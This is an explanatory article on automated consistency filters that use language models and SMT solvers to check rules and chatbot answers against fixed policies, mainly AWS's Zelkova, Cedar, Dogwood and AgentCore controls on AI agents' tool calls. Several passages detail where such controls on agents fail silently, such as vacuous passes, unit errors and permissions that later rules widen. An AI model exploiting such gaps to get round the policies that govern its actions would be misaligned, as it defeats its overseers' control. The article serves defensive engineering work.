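# Checking proposed rules against fixed constraints with AI: what automated consistency filters can and cannot guarantee

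## What a consistency filter does and what its verdicts mean

A consistency filter automatically compares a new or changed rule (the proposal) with rules that no proposal may break (the fixed constraints), then accepts, rejects or flags the proposal. The proposal might be an access policy for a company's cloud account, a regulation, a motion before the members of an online organisation or an amendment to a constitution. Many filters use formal logic to make the comparison. Someone first has to translate the rules from ordinary language into formulas or code, which is called formalization. A program called a solver then decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once and, if they can, gives an example. This is often an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which handles arithmetic as well as true-or-false logic. In many recent systems, a language model does the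 formalization and the solver does the proof.

Engineers worked on the logical half of this problem long before language models could help with the other half. *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements*, a 2018 paper on software specifications, describes the task as determining whether any system could satisfy every requirement at once and, if none could, finding the smallest group of requirements that conflict. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, makes consistency mandatory for any requirements specification, as *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) notes. In aviation, Barnat, Bauch and colleagues worked with Honeywell on checks that find contradictory and redundant requirements (*Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems*, 2015).

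The filter usually sits in front of a human reviewer, mainly to save the reviewer's time. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2024), recommends its policy checks to security teams on these grounds: approve the policies that conform automatically, and look harder at the ones that don't. Machines also notice things that tired people miss. The prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) turned up policy exceptions that earlier manual reviews had overlooked, though it raised some false alarms too, and its developers concluded that it could not replace a full manual review. (It tests loan applications against a lending policy. Nobody tests the policy itself, so it is a cousin of the consistency filter and no more than that.)

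### From text to formula

A consistency filter first checks that the proposal is well-formed, meaning that it follows the grammar of its language and refers only to things that exist. Passing this check means little, because a policy can be grammatically correct and still give strangers access to an account. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* rightly keeps grammar checks separate from checks against a customer's own security standards. When a language model writes the formula, the grammar check has to come after formalization, because the formula is what needs to parse.

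Formalization is easiest to follow on a small example. Suppose a firm has one fixed constraint, F: payments over 10,000 need two signatures. The treasurer submits a proposal, p, to let him pay on one signature in an emergency. Three facts describe any payment well enough for this purpose: its amount *a*, the number of signatures *s*, and whether there is an emergency, *e*. The rules then become:

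- F: if *a* > 10,000, then *s* ≥ 2
- R: if not *e*, then *s* ≥ 2
- p: if *e*, then *s* ≥ 1

R stands for the firm's existing rules that would remain once the proposal took effect. Here, that leaves the requirement for two signatures outside an emergency. The present procedure is stricter than F and requires two signatures on every payment. If R included that procedure unchanged, R alone would guarantee F. Adding p could not undo the guarantee, because in ordinary logic an extra statement can only rule situations out. The filter would therefore pass the treasurer's proposal and any other.

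### Consistent and compliant

A proposal is consistent if F ∧ R ∧ p is satisfiable (∧ means "and"), meaning that at least one possible situation satisfies both the proposal and the constraints. An emergency payment of 500 with one signature is such a situation, so the treasurer's proposal is consistent. This test is easy to pass. Even a rule that let him pay out any sum on one signature would pass, because he might use it only for small purchases such as stationery, which the constraints allow.

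Compliance is a stricter test. A proposal is compliant if R ∧ p entails F, meaning that every situation the rules allow also satisfies the constraints. No solver could check every possible payment individually, so the filter has the solver look for a single payment that satisfies R and p but breaks F. If the solver proves that there is none, the proposal is compliant. Here the solver finds an emergency payment of 12,000 with one signature. This payment is a counterexample, a concrete situation in which the property under test fails, and it shows the problem even to a board member with no training in logic. An easy repair is to limit the emergency power to payments of 10,000 or less and keep the two-signature rule for everything else. The solver then finds no counterexample.

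Now suppose the treasurer proposes making as many payments of up to 9,999 as he likes on his signature alone, with two signatures on anything larger. This rule is compliant, since any payment over 10,000 is also over 9,999 and therefore carries two signatures. But it also lets him send any total on his own signature, such as 99,990 in ten payments. The solver's verdict is still correct, because F covers only single payments and none of the formulas contains a variable for the running total. Someone has to notice that the firm cares about totals and write a new constraint, such as a daily limit on what one person can send. The same problem can arise from a series of rule changes that each pass when checked alone.

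### What the filter reports

AWS sells a service that tests chatbot answers against a company's written policies, and its verdicts distinguish claims that are merely consistent with a policy from claims that the policy proves. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, SATISFIABLE means that a claim could be true or false depending on facts nobody has supplied, while VALID means that the policy's rules prove it. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy that grants parental leave to employees who have worked for a year and submitted a form. If a chatbot tells an employee of two years that she qualifies but doesn't mention the form, the verdict is SATISFIABLE. The answer is consistent with the policy, but it could still be wrong because she may not have submitted the form.

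A filter can pass a proposal that it should have stopped, which is a false acceptance, or stop one that it should have passed, which is a false rejection. Recall, the share of acceptable inputs that the filter accepts, measures how well it avoids false rejections. When the filter sits in front of a reviewer, false acceptances are the more serious mistake. A wrongly rejected proposal normally still reaches a person, who can overrule the filter, but if the firm approves passing proposals automatically, nobody may look at a false acceptance until it does damage. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* describes a prototype that read the lending policy conservatively, which made extra work for staff, but its developers preferred that to missed violations.

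Some designs send a rejection back to the language model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) describes a driving system in which a model writes rules in a small fixed vocabulary. If the rules contain a format error or a contradiction, the system returns the error message to the model, which tries again until the output is "completely correct". But passing the check doesn't establish that much. It shows that the rules are well-formed and free of the contradictions the check can detect, but they can still be wrong.

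### Passing for the wrong reason

In logic, one set of statements entails another if there is no situation in which the first set holds and the second fails. This definition causes trouble when the first set contradicts itself, because such a set holds in no situation and therefore entails everything. For example, a contradictory rulebook entails both that the treasurer needs two signatures and that he needs none.

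How much harm a contradiction does depends on where it is. If R and p contradict each other, the proposal passes the compliance check, so the consistency check has to come first. Once R ∧ p is satisfiable, compliance implies consistency. If F contradicts itself, a filter that looks for consistency rejects every proposal, which people will at least notice. A filter that uses F as a premise and checks what follows from it is more dangerous, because everything follows from a contradiction. With either design, F needs its own consistency check before any proposal arrives.

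People miss contradictions even in short, famous texts. Kurt Gödel's ontological argument, a formal proof of God's existence, circulated from the early 1970s. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, by Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, recounts that nobody noticed Gödel's axioms were inconsistent until an automated theorem prover found the problem in 2013.

The opposite problem is a rule whose condition can never occur. Such a rule is true in every situation and constrains nothing, and a check passed this way is called a vacuous pass. The standard example, from hardware design, is the rule "every request eventually gets an acknowledgement", which is true of any circuit that never produces a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier finding by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification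 runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always point to a real problem somewhere. This could happen in the treasurer's firm if someone recorded amounts in thousands. A payment of 12,000 would enter the formula as 12, so the condition "*a* > 10,000" would apply only to payments above ten million. If the firm never makes payments that large, every proposal would comply with F.

The standard remedy is to test whether each part of the formula affected the result. In the simplest case, the tool replaces one part with "true" or "false" and runs the check again. If the formula still passes, that part did not affect the result. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial tools for hardware and software verification now do this routinely after a pass. It finds no equivalent for the hand-written checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its task, so the problem recurs there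 unnoticed. Anyone who writes their own consistency filter should probably assume that it lacks this safeguard too.

The two traps can also combine. AWS illustrates a contradictory policy with the rules "All employees get vacation days" and "No employees get vacation days". Taken literally, these don't contradict each other, because both are true of a firm with no employees. If both are written as if-then rules, the form AWS recommends, a solver given only these rules will find them satisfiable. The conflict appears only when a question involves an actual employee. Showing that F is satisfiable is therefore not enough. The useful test adds each rule's condition in turn (suppose there is an employee; suppose a payment exceeds 10,000) and checks whether the whole set can still hold.

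*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes a system for Taiwanese financial law that runs the checks in the right order. A language model writes the statutes as constraints, and a solver confirms that they are satisfiable on their own. The system adds the facts of an enforcement case, and the assumption that no penalty is due, only after this check. If the combination is unsatisfiable, the firm has broken the law, and the solver then searches for the smallest change to the facts that would remove the penalty.

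A case from Hsia and colleagues shows how easily a verdict of consistency can be mistaken for one of compliance. An insurer had a capital ratio of about 111%, which put it in a bracket (50% to 150%) with compulsory corrective measures. It had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. The solver proved the violation and proposed a single change, carrying out the plan, which Hsia and colleagues write would bring the firm back into compliance. But their formula for that bracket also requires the removal of a person and an approval relating to assets, and the case facts they print mention neither. The system leaves unmentioned facts open, so the solver could treat both requirements as met. On the printed formulas, then, the result shows only that the firm *could* be compliant after carrying out the plan, not that it would be.

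### Translation errors and specification errors

The solver's proof applies only to the formula. A translation error occurs when the formula differs in meaning from the text, as with the amounts in thousands. A specification error occurs when the translation is correct but the text or the constraint is not what its authors wanted, as with the payments of 9,999. Someone who reads logic has to compare the formula with the text to find translation errors, while finding specification errors requires someone who knows what the rule is for to check the text against that purpose.

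It isn't always obvious whether an unwanted verdict comes from a faulty translation or from a gap in the written policy. AWS warns that its service might find "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" valid if the translated policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. If the school's written policy requires a genuine note, the translation left out that requirement. If the written policy only mentions "a doctor's note", the translation is faithful and the school has to fix its policy.

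Hsia and colleagues had people review a language model's translation of 87 enforcement cases into solver code, and 75 of the translations (86.2%) were right the first time. Typical errors in the rest included constraints that contradicted each other, which a solver can detect. In other cases the model left out the clients whom a violation affected, or failed to set a fine to zero where it should have, and those mistakes can leave the formulas consistent. The system had another safeguard, because the regulator had already imposed a penalty in each case. If the solver found no violation, the formulas had to be wrong, and the system had the model rewrite them. This check isn't available for a newly drafted rule, which has no known outcome to compare against.

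The alternative is to skip the formulas and ask a language model for the verdict directly. Hsia and colleagues tried this on 63 cases that had a lawful solution and 24 into which they had planted a contradiction. The model alone recognised only 13 of the 63 as solvable, and it judged 8 of the 24 contradictory ones solvable. The combined system got everything right, but that score is close to circular, since the solver's answers served as the ground truth. Newer models may well do better alone, but their verdicts would still lack the proof that a solver gives when it finds the formulas it received unsatisfiable.

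One way to look for translation errors is to formalize the same material twice and have a solver compare the results. AWS does something like this with several language models at once. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for building tests of AI agents, compares two descriptions of a task: a list of checks, such as "look up the inventory before assigning a warehouse picker", and a model of how the agent's world works. The solver searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies one description and violates the other. Finding one proves that the descriptions disagree, but not which is wrong, since the checks may be too weak or the world model may be too strict. If both descriptions contain the same mistake, it produces no conflict.

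### A pipeline for driving rules

*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) describes a design for self-driving cars that combines all the stages. In the first half of the pipeline, a language model takes a goal in plain English, breaks it into conditions, merges duplicates and translates the rest into first-order logic, which can express statements such as "for every *x*". The model also judges which conditions are necessary for the goal and which combinations are sufficient. The second half is the filter, which admits a rule to the knowledge base only if it passes every check. The filter first checks syntax and schema, including whether the rule's terms correspond to real parts of the system. It then looks for contradictions with rules already in the knowledge base. Last, it checks that the new rule preserves the safety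 invariants, which are properties that must hold before and after every change.

The trial covered two scenarios, merging into heavy traffic and holding a constant speed on a highway. It ran only the rule-writing half, on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Rehan and colleagues report no verification results, and they list automated solvers that detect conflicts between new and existing rules as future work. The trial is therefore evidence about a language model's ability to draft rules, but not about how well the filter would catch bad ones.

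The drafts give some idea of the errors the filter would have to catch. In the merging scenario, the model labelled two of four conditions as individually necessary, but at the next step it listed each of the four, on its own, as a minimal necessary set. These answers contradict each other, because a one-member set is necessary only if its member is. Rehan and colleagues conclude that some conditions matter only in combination, which is hard to reconcile with one-member sets. In the highway scenario, the model listed four conditions as enough to guarantee a constant speed: an attentive driver, a legal speed, sufficient tyre grip and no sudden changes in traffic. The list omits obstacles, so a compliance check with sensible constraints should return a counterexample such as a fallen tree.

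The sample translations are worse. The model rendered "driver maintains control of the vehicle" as a rule that there is no collision if the distances in front and behind are safe and there is no lane change. It rendered "sufficient distance from other vehicles to merge safely" as a rule that the distances are safe if traffic is not dense, which wrongly turns a demand on the driver into a claim about traffic. Both rules are well-formed, but neither applies in the merging scenario, where the car changes lanes in dense traffic, so both would pass a consistency check there vacuously.

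Some of the fixed constraints also came from ChatGPT. Rehan and colleagues used it to extend a published formalization of German traffic rules and a basic set of physical principles that they had written themselves. They report no check that the enlarged set is free of contradictions.

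## Cloud access policies: both sides written in a formal language

Companies that rent storage and computing from AWS already write their access rules in a language that AWS's machines execute, and they can write the fixed constraint in the same language. A filter can then compare the two directly, with no translation step to introduce errors. This case involves no language model until its last part, so it shows what the logical half of a filter can do on its own.

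An access policy determines which requests are allowed. A request names a principal (the person or program asking), an action such as reading, and a resource such as a file. It also includes details such as the time and the sender's network address. An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. AWS allows a request only if it matches at least one allow statement and no deny statements, so AWS refuses anything the policy doesn't mention.

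### From a policy to a formula

AWS analyses these policies with an engine called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues described in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018). Zelkova turns each statement into a condition on the request and joins the conditions into one formula, (A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …). The As come from the allow statements and the Ds from the deny statements, while ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy grants.

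Their example is a university course folder. Under the first policy, X, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers. Under the second, Y, everyone can read everything in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. Suppose X is the reference and a lecturer proposes Y because it is shorter. Both policies cover only reading, so two variables are enough, *u* for the user and *r* for the file:

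- X: (*u* = student ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*u* = assistant ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))
- Y: *r* is in the course folder ∧ ¬(*u* = student ∧ *r* = answers)

A consistency check alone would pass Y, because both policies let a student read the exam. The compliance check has the solver look for a request that satisfies Y but not X. One such request has *u* = stranger and *r* = answers. X refuses it because a stranger is neither a student nor an assistant. Y grants it because the file is in the folder and the exception covers only students, so the lecturer's shorter policy would have let anyone on the internet read the exam answers.

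She could limit Y to students and assistants. The solver would still find a counterexample, such as a student reading the class roster, which is in the same folder. If she then names the exam and the answers instead of the whole folder, the solver looks for a counterexample and finds none. Her policy now grants exactly the requests that X grants.

In 2018 Zelkova reported only whether one policy was more permissive than the other, less permissive, equivalent or incomparable. It did not yet show users the offending request, and Backes and colleagues listed showing concrete examples as future work.

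Before Zelkova, some customers searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard (*) in place of a user's name. Such searches miss faults that depend on what an operator means. Backes and colleagues give two policies for a message queue that differ only in the prefix "ForAllValues". The first policy, without the prefix, accepts messages only from a named source. The second checks the source only if the request states one, so a request that states no source passes vacuously and anybody can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly reports that the second policy allows public access and the first does not.

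Wildcards also make policies hard to compare. In the worst case, comparing two AWS policies is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every input. Z3 and CVC4, two widely used solvers, failed to determine whether any text fits the pattern "ab\*b\*b\*b" but not "a\*b\*b\*b". (None does, because any text that fits the first pattern also fits the second.) AWS wrote an extension to Z3 for such cases. Zelkova runs all three solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. It answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. When the solvers run out of time, or a policy uses a construct that Zelkova can't handle, the verdict is "unknown". A filter's guarantee holds only if it treats that verdict as a failure.

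### Comparing a proposal with a reference

AWS opened this kind of comparison to its customers in November 2023 (*IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning*, 2023). IAM is the AWS service that manages identities and permissions. The main check, CheckNoNewAccess, returns PASS if a new policy grants nothing that the existing one refuses, and FAIL otherwise. A second check looks for particular actions. In AWS's example, it fails a policy that would let its holder stop and delete the account's activity log. A third check, which AWS added in June 2024, looks for public access. A team can run the checks on every proposed change to its code.

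The meaning of a PASS depends on the policy in the first slot. If that is the previous version of the policy, a PASS shows only that the change hasn't widened access, and the check misses any unintended access the old version already allowed. AWS therefore publishes sample reference policies that customers can use instead. A reference policy serves as a fixed constraint because it sets an upper limit on what any policy may grant.

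If every new version of a policy passes a check that it grants no more access than the version before it, no series of changes can grant access that the original refused. If the second version grants no more than the first, and the third no more than the second, then the third grants no more than the first. But if a reviewer overrules a FAIL and the wider policy becomes the next reference, later versions can pass even though they grant access that the original refused.

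Writing the reference takes care, because anything it doesn't allow counts as new access. Backes and colleagues imagine a university that wants people to read its files only from its own network. The reference has one statement that allows reading from that network and another that allows every other action from anywhere. The second statement gives no one access, because the reference never goes into force. It limits the check to reading. Without it, a proposal to let staff upload files would fail.

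The comparison also checks only for new access, so a policy that locks out every user passes. To catch that mistake, someone has to specify a set of requests that the policy must grant. Zelkova can check this too, and AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, uses it to confirm that new customers have given the service the permissions it needs.

### Cedar, a language built to be analysed

The IAM policy language grew with AWS's services, and Zelkova has to handle whatever it contains. AWS took the opposite approach with Cedar, a newer language for access rules in any application. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cedar* how they chose the language's features so that a solver could always answer questions about its policies. Cedar has no general loops, and evaluating a policy can't change anything.

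These limits allow a translation into SMT that is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that anything the solver proves about the formula is true of the policy, completeness means that any counterexample to the formula is a real one, and decidability means that a procedure exists that always reaches an answer. According to Cutler and colleagues, no earlier language for access rules had all three properties. The translation achieves them partly by avoiding statements that begin "for every". For example, groups in Cedar can contain other groups, but never in a circle. The compiler expresses this rule as a finite list of conditions on particular items instead of one claim about all possible groups, which would be the more obvious translation. On Cutler and colleagues' example applications, translating and solving a question took 75 milliseconds on average.

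TinyTodo, an invented app for to-do lists, illustrates the analysis. One policy lets every user create lists and see which lists they own, while another forbids interns to create lists. Suppose a developer merges the two into a single policy that grants both rights to everyone but interns. The solver returns a counterexample in which Aaron, an intern, asks to see his own lists. The old policies allow this request, but the merged one denies it. The fix is to apply the exception only to creating lists. A check for new access would have missed the error, because the merged policy only removes access. The analysis found it by testing for equivalence, which detects both added and removed access.

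Cutler and colleagues also proved theorems about Cedar itself. They modeled the language in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that it never grants a request by default, that the order of policies makes no difference and that the translation into SMT is faithful. The software that customers run is a separate program, written in Rust. The team tested whether it behaves like the model by running both on a large number of random inputs and comparing the results, which does not prove that they agree on every input.

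*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that when a policy causes an error during evaluation, Cedar ignores that policy and decides the request using the others. If the faulty policy is a prohibition, Cedar may allow a request that the policy should have blocked. Cedar's validator reduces this security risk by comparing policies with a description of the application's data, which rules out most such errors in advance.

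The tradeoff is that Cedar judges each request alone. It can stop a payment above 10,000, but it cannot express a limit on the day's total, which is what was needed to stop the treasurer's payments of 9,999. In 2026 AWS released a second language, Dogwood, whose conditions can refer to what a user or program has already done. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that AWS created a separate language because policies with such conditions lose Cedar's formal analysis.

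InfoQ describes an AWS example in which a policy caps transfers at 5,000 dollars by adding up *completed* transfers. If three transfers of 2,000 dollars arrive together, none has completed when the check runs, so the total is zero and all three go through. A cap that adds up *requested* transfers stops the third. The two policies differ by one word, and analysis would help with policies like these, but AWS's solver-based tools can't compare them.

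### What a pass guarantees

A PASS from a check for new access means that the new policy grants no request that the reference refuses, among all the requests the model can represent. This covers every user name, file path and network address, including those that nobody has created yet. Ordinary testing covers only the requests that someone tries. Backes and colleagues mention customers who tried to list every possible request and soon found it hopeless. The guarantee doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right test, but it does assume that AWS encoded its own language correctly and that the solver has no bug.

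Comparing a proposal with a reference policy does not show whether the reference is right. Policy X lets students read the exam. AWS policies can include conditions on dates, but X has none, so students could read the exam the night before they sit it. If the university adopts X as its reference, every proposal that keeps this mistake will pass.

The check also doesn't cover who holds which role or what people do with their access. If an administrator enters a student as a teaching assistant by mistake, the student gets the answers even though no formula has changed. An assistant who may read the answers can send them to a friend, because the policy no longer applies once the file is open.

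The check can also miss access that depends on several policies, because it compares just two at a time. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that privilege escalation, in which someone uses the rights they have to gain more, often involves relations between resources in different services. For example, a student who can't read the answers might still have permission to edit a grading program that can read them.

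Getting the reference right may be the hardest part in practice. *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, an Amazon talk, says that few customers have the skills to specify formally what they want. The original Access Analyzer therefore listed what a policy allowed, and customers marked which findings were intended. For public access, AWS wrote the definition itself. As *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes it, a policy should name a limited number of trusted parties, and it is public if it gives access to anyone else. Applying this definition still takes judgement, because an office network may contain hundreds of addresses, and if each one counts as a separate party, an ordinary office rule can look public.

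Amazon's own engineers produced the figures on Zelkova's speed and most of the work on Cedar. Some outside evidence suggests that the method is useful. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how Stedi, a software company, built its own translation of AWS policies for Z3 to show that its staff can never reach customers' data. But Stedi's system is separate from Amazon's, so its experience doesn't test Amazon's.

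### When a language model drafts the policy

AWS has since added a language model that translates written rules into Cedar. It is part of Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that controls AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions such as issuing a refund. The service checks every action an agent attempts through AWS's gateway against the customer's policies before allowing it. The service left its trial phase in March 2026, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that teams can write their rules in ordinary English.

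AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a loop that begins with a language model translating the English into Cedar. The validator checks that the draft refers only to tools and inputs that exist, then a solver looks for logical faults. The findings guide corrections to the draft. AWS claims that this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

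The solver looks for a short list of faults:

- A policy can never apply. AWS's example allows refunds if the customer's tier is Gold *and* Platinum, where the author meant "or".
- A policy always applies, such as one that allows a discount if the order is for at least 100 items or for fewer than 100.
- One policy cancels another. A rule that lets Gold customers process refunds under 100 dollars has no effect if another forbids them any refund under 500.

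By default, AWS does not save a policy that produces such a finding. A customer can switch to a more lenient mode, where only the check against the tool descriptions still applies, according to AWS's *Policy create and update*.

These checks are useful, and they include a safeguard against vacuous rules, which home-made filters tend to lack. But none of them compares the draft with the English text. If the text allows refunds under 500 dollars and the model writes 5,000, the policy still passes, because it is well-formed, allows some refunds and refuses others, and conflicts with nothing. Most translation errors would pass for the same reason, since they produce policies that somebody might have wanted, and the checks only detect policies that hardly anyone would want.

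Once the customer has a version they trust, the solver can also compare later edits against it. In an example from AWS, a discount rule originally excluded limited-edition products, and the edited version excludes them only in orders of more than 200. The comparison shows that the edit makes the rule more permissive, although it looks like an added restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items gets the discount under the new rule but not under the old one. A person can then decide whether the change was intended. This check can't be used on the first draft of a policy, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

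AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* suggests where translation can go wrong. It warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable" and against sentences of the form "A or B and C". For example, a rule might allow a refund if the customer is a premium member or the item is faulty and there is a receipt. It is unclear whether premium members need a receipt, and both readings can be written as valid Cedar. The guide also lists as a mistake a rule that lets certain users update insurance coverage without saying when. That rule is clear, and it is a mistake only if its author intended further conditions, which a solver cannot check.

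AgentCore now also accepts policies written in Dogwood, but its automated checks on Dogwood drafts are weaker. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the service splits a document into single rules, sets aside those Dogwood can't express and translates the rest. For instance, it sets aside a ban on weekend wire transfers because Dogwood can't represent weekdays. The final validation covers only grammar and names, and AWS acknowledges that it "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant". For example, a refund limit of 2,500 dollars becomes the number 2500 with no unit, so if the refund tool counts in cents, the policy blocks refunds above 25 dollars.

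In one translation that AWS presents as a success, the model introduced a subtler weakness by turning a prohibition into a permission. The English rule forbids initiating a transfer unless the caller's identity has been verified for that account within the past 15 minutes, and the model wrote a policy that allows transfers after such a verification. The effect is the same as long as no other policy allows transfers, because the system refuses whatever no policy permits. But if someone later adds a rule that allows transfers under $100, an unverified transfer of $50 will go through, since a single matching permission is enough. A prohibition with an exception for verified callers would have overridden the new rule. AWS's Cedar guide recommends prohibitions for this purpose.

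AWS shows each policy next to the sentence it came from and leaves the final judgement to a human reviewer. The reviewer would probably approve this policy, because at the time of review it does what the sentence requires. In Cedar, comparing the old and new versions would catch the later mistake, but that comparison isn't available here because the policy depends on what happened earlier in the session.

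## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: policies translated by language models

Most organisations write their rules in ordinary English and have no formal version. AWS designed Automated Reasoning checks, the service behind the VALID and SATISFIABLE verdicts described earlier, for such organisations. Language models translate both the company's policy and the statement under test into logic, and a solver compares the two. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the service's engineers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works and how often it makes mistakes.

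The service checks statements, usually a chatbot's answers to customers, rather than proposed rules. The written policy serves as the fixed constraints, and an answer passes only if it follows logically from the policy. But checking a proposed rule written in English raises the same translation problem, and An and colleagues measured how many wrong statements got through.

### Building the policy model

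The first half of the system turns a document into a policy model, which consists of a list of variables and a set of rules. Each variable has a type and an English description. The rules are written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for giving problems to solvers. SMT-LIB puts the operator first, so "if *x*, then *y*" becomes (=> x y).

Language models get worse at this kind of work as the text gets longer, so the system first splits the document into passages. A model reads each passage, picks out the statements that can become rules, and writes the variables and formulas for them. If a formula is malformed, the system sends the error back to the model, which tries to fix the formula.

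Different passages often need the same variable, which the model may have named differently each time. The system therefore computes an embedding for each variable (a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings) and merges the variables whose embeddings are close. It renames variables that share a name but not a meaning, then rewrites the rules to match and drops exact duplicates. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. Merging seems like an easy way to introduce translation errors. For example, if the system merged the date of booking with the date of travel, every rule about either date would still be well-formed.

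Next, a linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns, reports unused variables, rules that contradict each other and groups of rules with no connection to the rest. The customer can then read the rules either in SMT-LIB or in stilted English that the system builds from fixed templates. A language model would write better English, but it might add something that isn't in the rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, customers also get a fidelity report, which scores how completely and accurately the rules represent the document and links each rule to the sentences behind it.

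Few people will read 1,467 rules carefully, so the system also offers tests. A customer can write a question and answer, along with the verdict they expect. If the service returns a different verdict, either the policy model is wrong or the service mistranslated the test. Symbolic test generation rules out mistranslation because the solver finds situations to test by searching the policy model, so each test starts as a formula and comes with a verdict the solver has proved. If the customer disagrees with that verdict and has understood their own policy, the mistake must be in the policy model.

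Since June 2026 AWS has automated some of the repairs. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one workflow that works out what changes would make a policy pass the customer's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions to make translations less ambiguous. The first is convenient, but its changes need review because it edits the rules that are supposed to stay fixed, and a policy can pass all the customer's tests and still be wrong in cases they don't cover.

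### From a statement to a verdict

The second half of the system translates the statement being tested into premises, P, and a conclusion, C. In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the conclusion is that she can enter the park.

Three language models each translate the statement separately. The solver then compares the translations, counting logically equivalent formulas as the same even if they look different. Each premise-conclusion pair gets a confidence score, which is the share of translations that entail "if P, then C" without contradicting P. The second condition is needed because a translation that rules out P vacuously entails "if P, then C" for any C. If two models conclude that the visitor can't enter and the third concludes that she can, the first reading scores 2/3 and the other 1/3. By default the service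 requires 3/3.

It then returns the first of these verdicts that applies, where M is the policy model:

- TooComplex: the text or its translation is too long.
- TranslationAmbiguous: the confidence score is below the threshold.
- NoTranslations: the models can't express the text in the policy's variables.
- Impossible: M contradicts P.
- Invalid: M and P together prove that C is false.
- Valid: M and P together prove that C is true.
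- Satisfiable: M and P leave C open.

If a policy contradicts itself, every chatbot answer follows logically from it, but the policy also contradicts every premise. The service returns Impossible because it checks for that result before Valid.

An and colleagues describe the three-way comparison for statements but not for the policy. If the policy model contains a mistake, the solver will compare the answer with the wrong rules, even if all three models translate the answer perfectly. Only the linter, the tests and the customer's own reading of the policy can catch such a mistake.

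### The park example

An and colleagues demonstrate the system on an invented park. Admission is $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of their final admission in credits. Each credit is worth $1 and costs 60 cents, and credits are sold in lots of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to the visitor's total spending.

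A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot tells her that it isn't enough, which seems right at first:

- Without credits, the low-season price of $37.50 falls to $22.50 after the 40% discount. The processing fee brings it to $32.50 and the tax to $35.75, so she is 35 cents short.
- With 15 credits, the discount is only 25%, which leaves $28.125, and the fee brings that to $38.125. The credits cover $15 of this and cost her $9. She pays the other $23.125 in cash, so she spends $32.125, or $35.3375 with tax. She gets in with six cents to spare.

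The service returned Satisfiable and gave both scenarios. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two older Anthropic models, judged the chatbot's answer correct. Both calculated the $35.75 and then dismissed the credits because they reduce the discount. Newer models may well find the cheaper option, but the solver doesn't need anyone to think of it first.

The verdict blocks a wrong answer but isn't quite right. The chatbot's answer is false, not merely unproven, because the visitor can get in. The policy model treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about her, when she can choose how many to buy. The correct answer ("Yes, that's enough") would also come back as Satisfiable, because the model allows for a scenario in which she buys no credits and falls short. To pass, the chatbot would have to mention the credits. A filter this strict will reject many answers that most people would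 call correct.

The result also assumes that "final admission" includes the $10 processing fee, which lets her use up to 19 credits. If the limit applied to the discounted price alone, she could use only 14, no purchase would bring her total under $35.40, and the chatbot would have been right. The solver can't determine which reading the park intended.

### How often wrong answers got through

For their main test, An and colleagues adapted ConditionalQA, a published set of questions about policy documents whose answers often hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that should fail. They made most of these mechanically, by removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory answers. They ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had reviewed.

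With all three translations required to agree, the service accepted 169 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. The rate of false acceptance looks very different depending on what those 10 are divided by:

- Out of all 1,689 decisions, 10 is 0.6%. An and colleagues define soundness as the remainder, 99.4%.
- Out of the 558 decisions on answers that should have failed, it is 1.8%. This is the chance that a wrong answer gets through.
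- Out of the 179 acceptances, it is 5.6%. This is the chance that an answer marked Valid is wrong, about one in 18.

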